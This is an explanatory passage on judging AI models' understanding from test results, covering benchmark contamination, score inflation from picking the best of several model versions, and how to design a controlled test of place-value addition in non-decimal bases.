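Right answers are weaker evidence of understanding when the test questions were in the training data. Suppose half of them were, and that any system gets those right from memory. A system using the rule now succeeds 97.5% of the time and one using the shortcut 80%. Each right answer favours the rule by only 1.2 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by about 7 to 1, compared with 99 to 1 without contamination. A wrong answer still favours the shortcut by 8 to 1, because it can only come from a question the system hadn't seen. Contamination therefore weakens the evidence from successes but not from failures, the reverse of what an awkward format does.

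Freeborn reports that researchers have extracted exact passages of training text from language models, but that such recitation is very rare compared with everything else the models do. This is good evidence that the models don't work mainly by recitation. It is weaker evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answers to a particular benchmark, because popular test questions appear on many websites and are more likely to be memorised than most text.

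A developer can also inflate a score without training on a single test question. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% right in the long run, and releases the one that does best on a test of 100 questions. If their luck is independent, the winner will score about 87% on average, and it will fall back to about 80% on new questions. Majumdar gives a general limit on this kind of inflation:

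average inflation ≤ √(2I / n)

Here n is the number of test questions and I is the mutual information between the questions and the final system, which measures how much the choice of system depended on the questions. If the system was chosen from 20 versions, I is at most the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the inflation can't average more than 24 percentage points with 100 questions or 2.4 points with 10,000. If the system has memorised the questions, I can be so large that the formula gives no useful limit.

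Training for a test can give a model an advantage even when the questions are new. A developer who trains a model on thousands of puzzles in the style of a test may teach it the habits of the people who write the test, such as a fondness for symmetry. Knowing those habits would also help on new puzzles by the same people. This may partly explain why the models in PotARCin did so much worse on the researchers' own puzzles than on the public ones.

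### Building a sound test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model understands how place value works in bases other than ten. The most obvious other explanation for a correct answer is that the model is adding in base 10 out of habit. In base 9, 12 + 13 is 25, just as it is in base 10, so that question can't rule this out. If she draws two-digit sums at random, about 24% will have the same answer in both bases. She should use only sums that need a carry in base 9, such as 27 + 62. The model might also succeed because it is familiar with the bases that programmers use, so she should include bases 5, 7 and 13 as well as 8 and 16, and report the results for each base separately.

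She should write the questions after the model's training has ended, generate the numbers at random, and not reuse them once the results are public. Each question should name the base, and she should include a few easy ones to check that the model uses it. She should let the model write out its working, unless the claim is about what it can do without any. She should also give it base-10 sums of the same length. If it gets 98% of those right and 70% of the base-9 ones, trouble copying digits or following the answer format can't explain the gap. A group of people who have just learned the rule should take the same test, so that she knows how many mistakes to expect from someone who understands it.

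Requiring a perfect score would be a mistake, because a system that uses the rule and gets each question right 95% of the time will get 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time. With a pass mark of 17, it will pass 98% of the time, and a system whose shortcut works on 60% of questions will pass less than 2% of the time, provided the questions are different enough for the results to be independent. The tester should set the pass mark in advance and say which explanations for a failure she will accept and how she would check them.

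If the evidence doesn't justify the scope of a claim, Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing either the system or the target of understanding. A model that passes this addition test can add two-digit numbers in the bases tested. Testing whether it can explain why carrying works or invent its own base would require different questions. If the model passes only when it can run a program, the result applies to the model and the program together.
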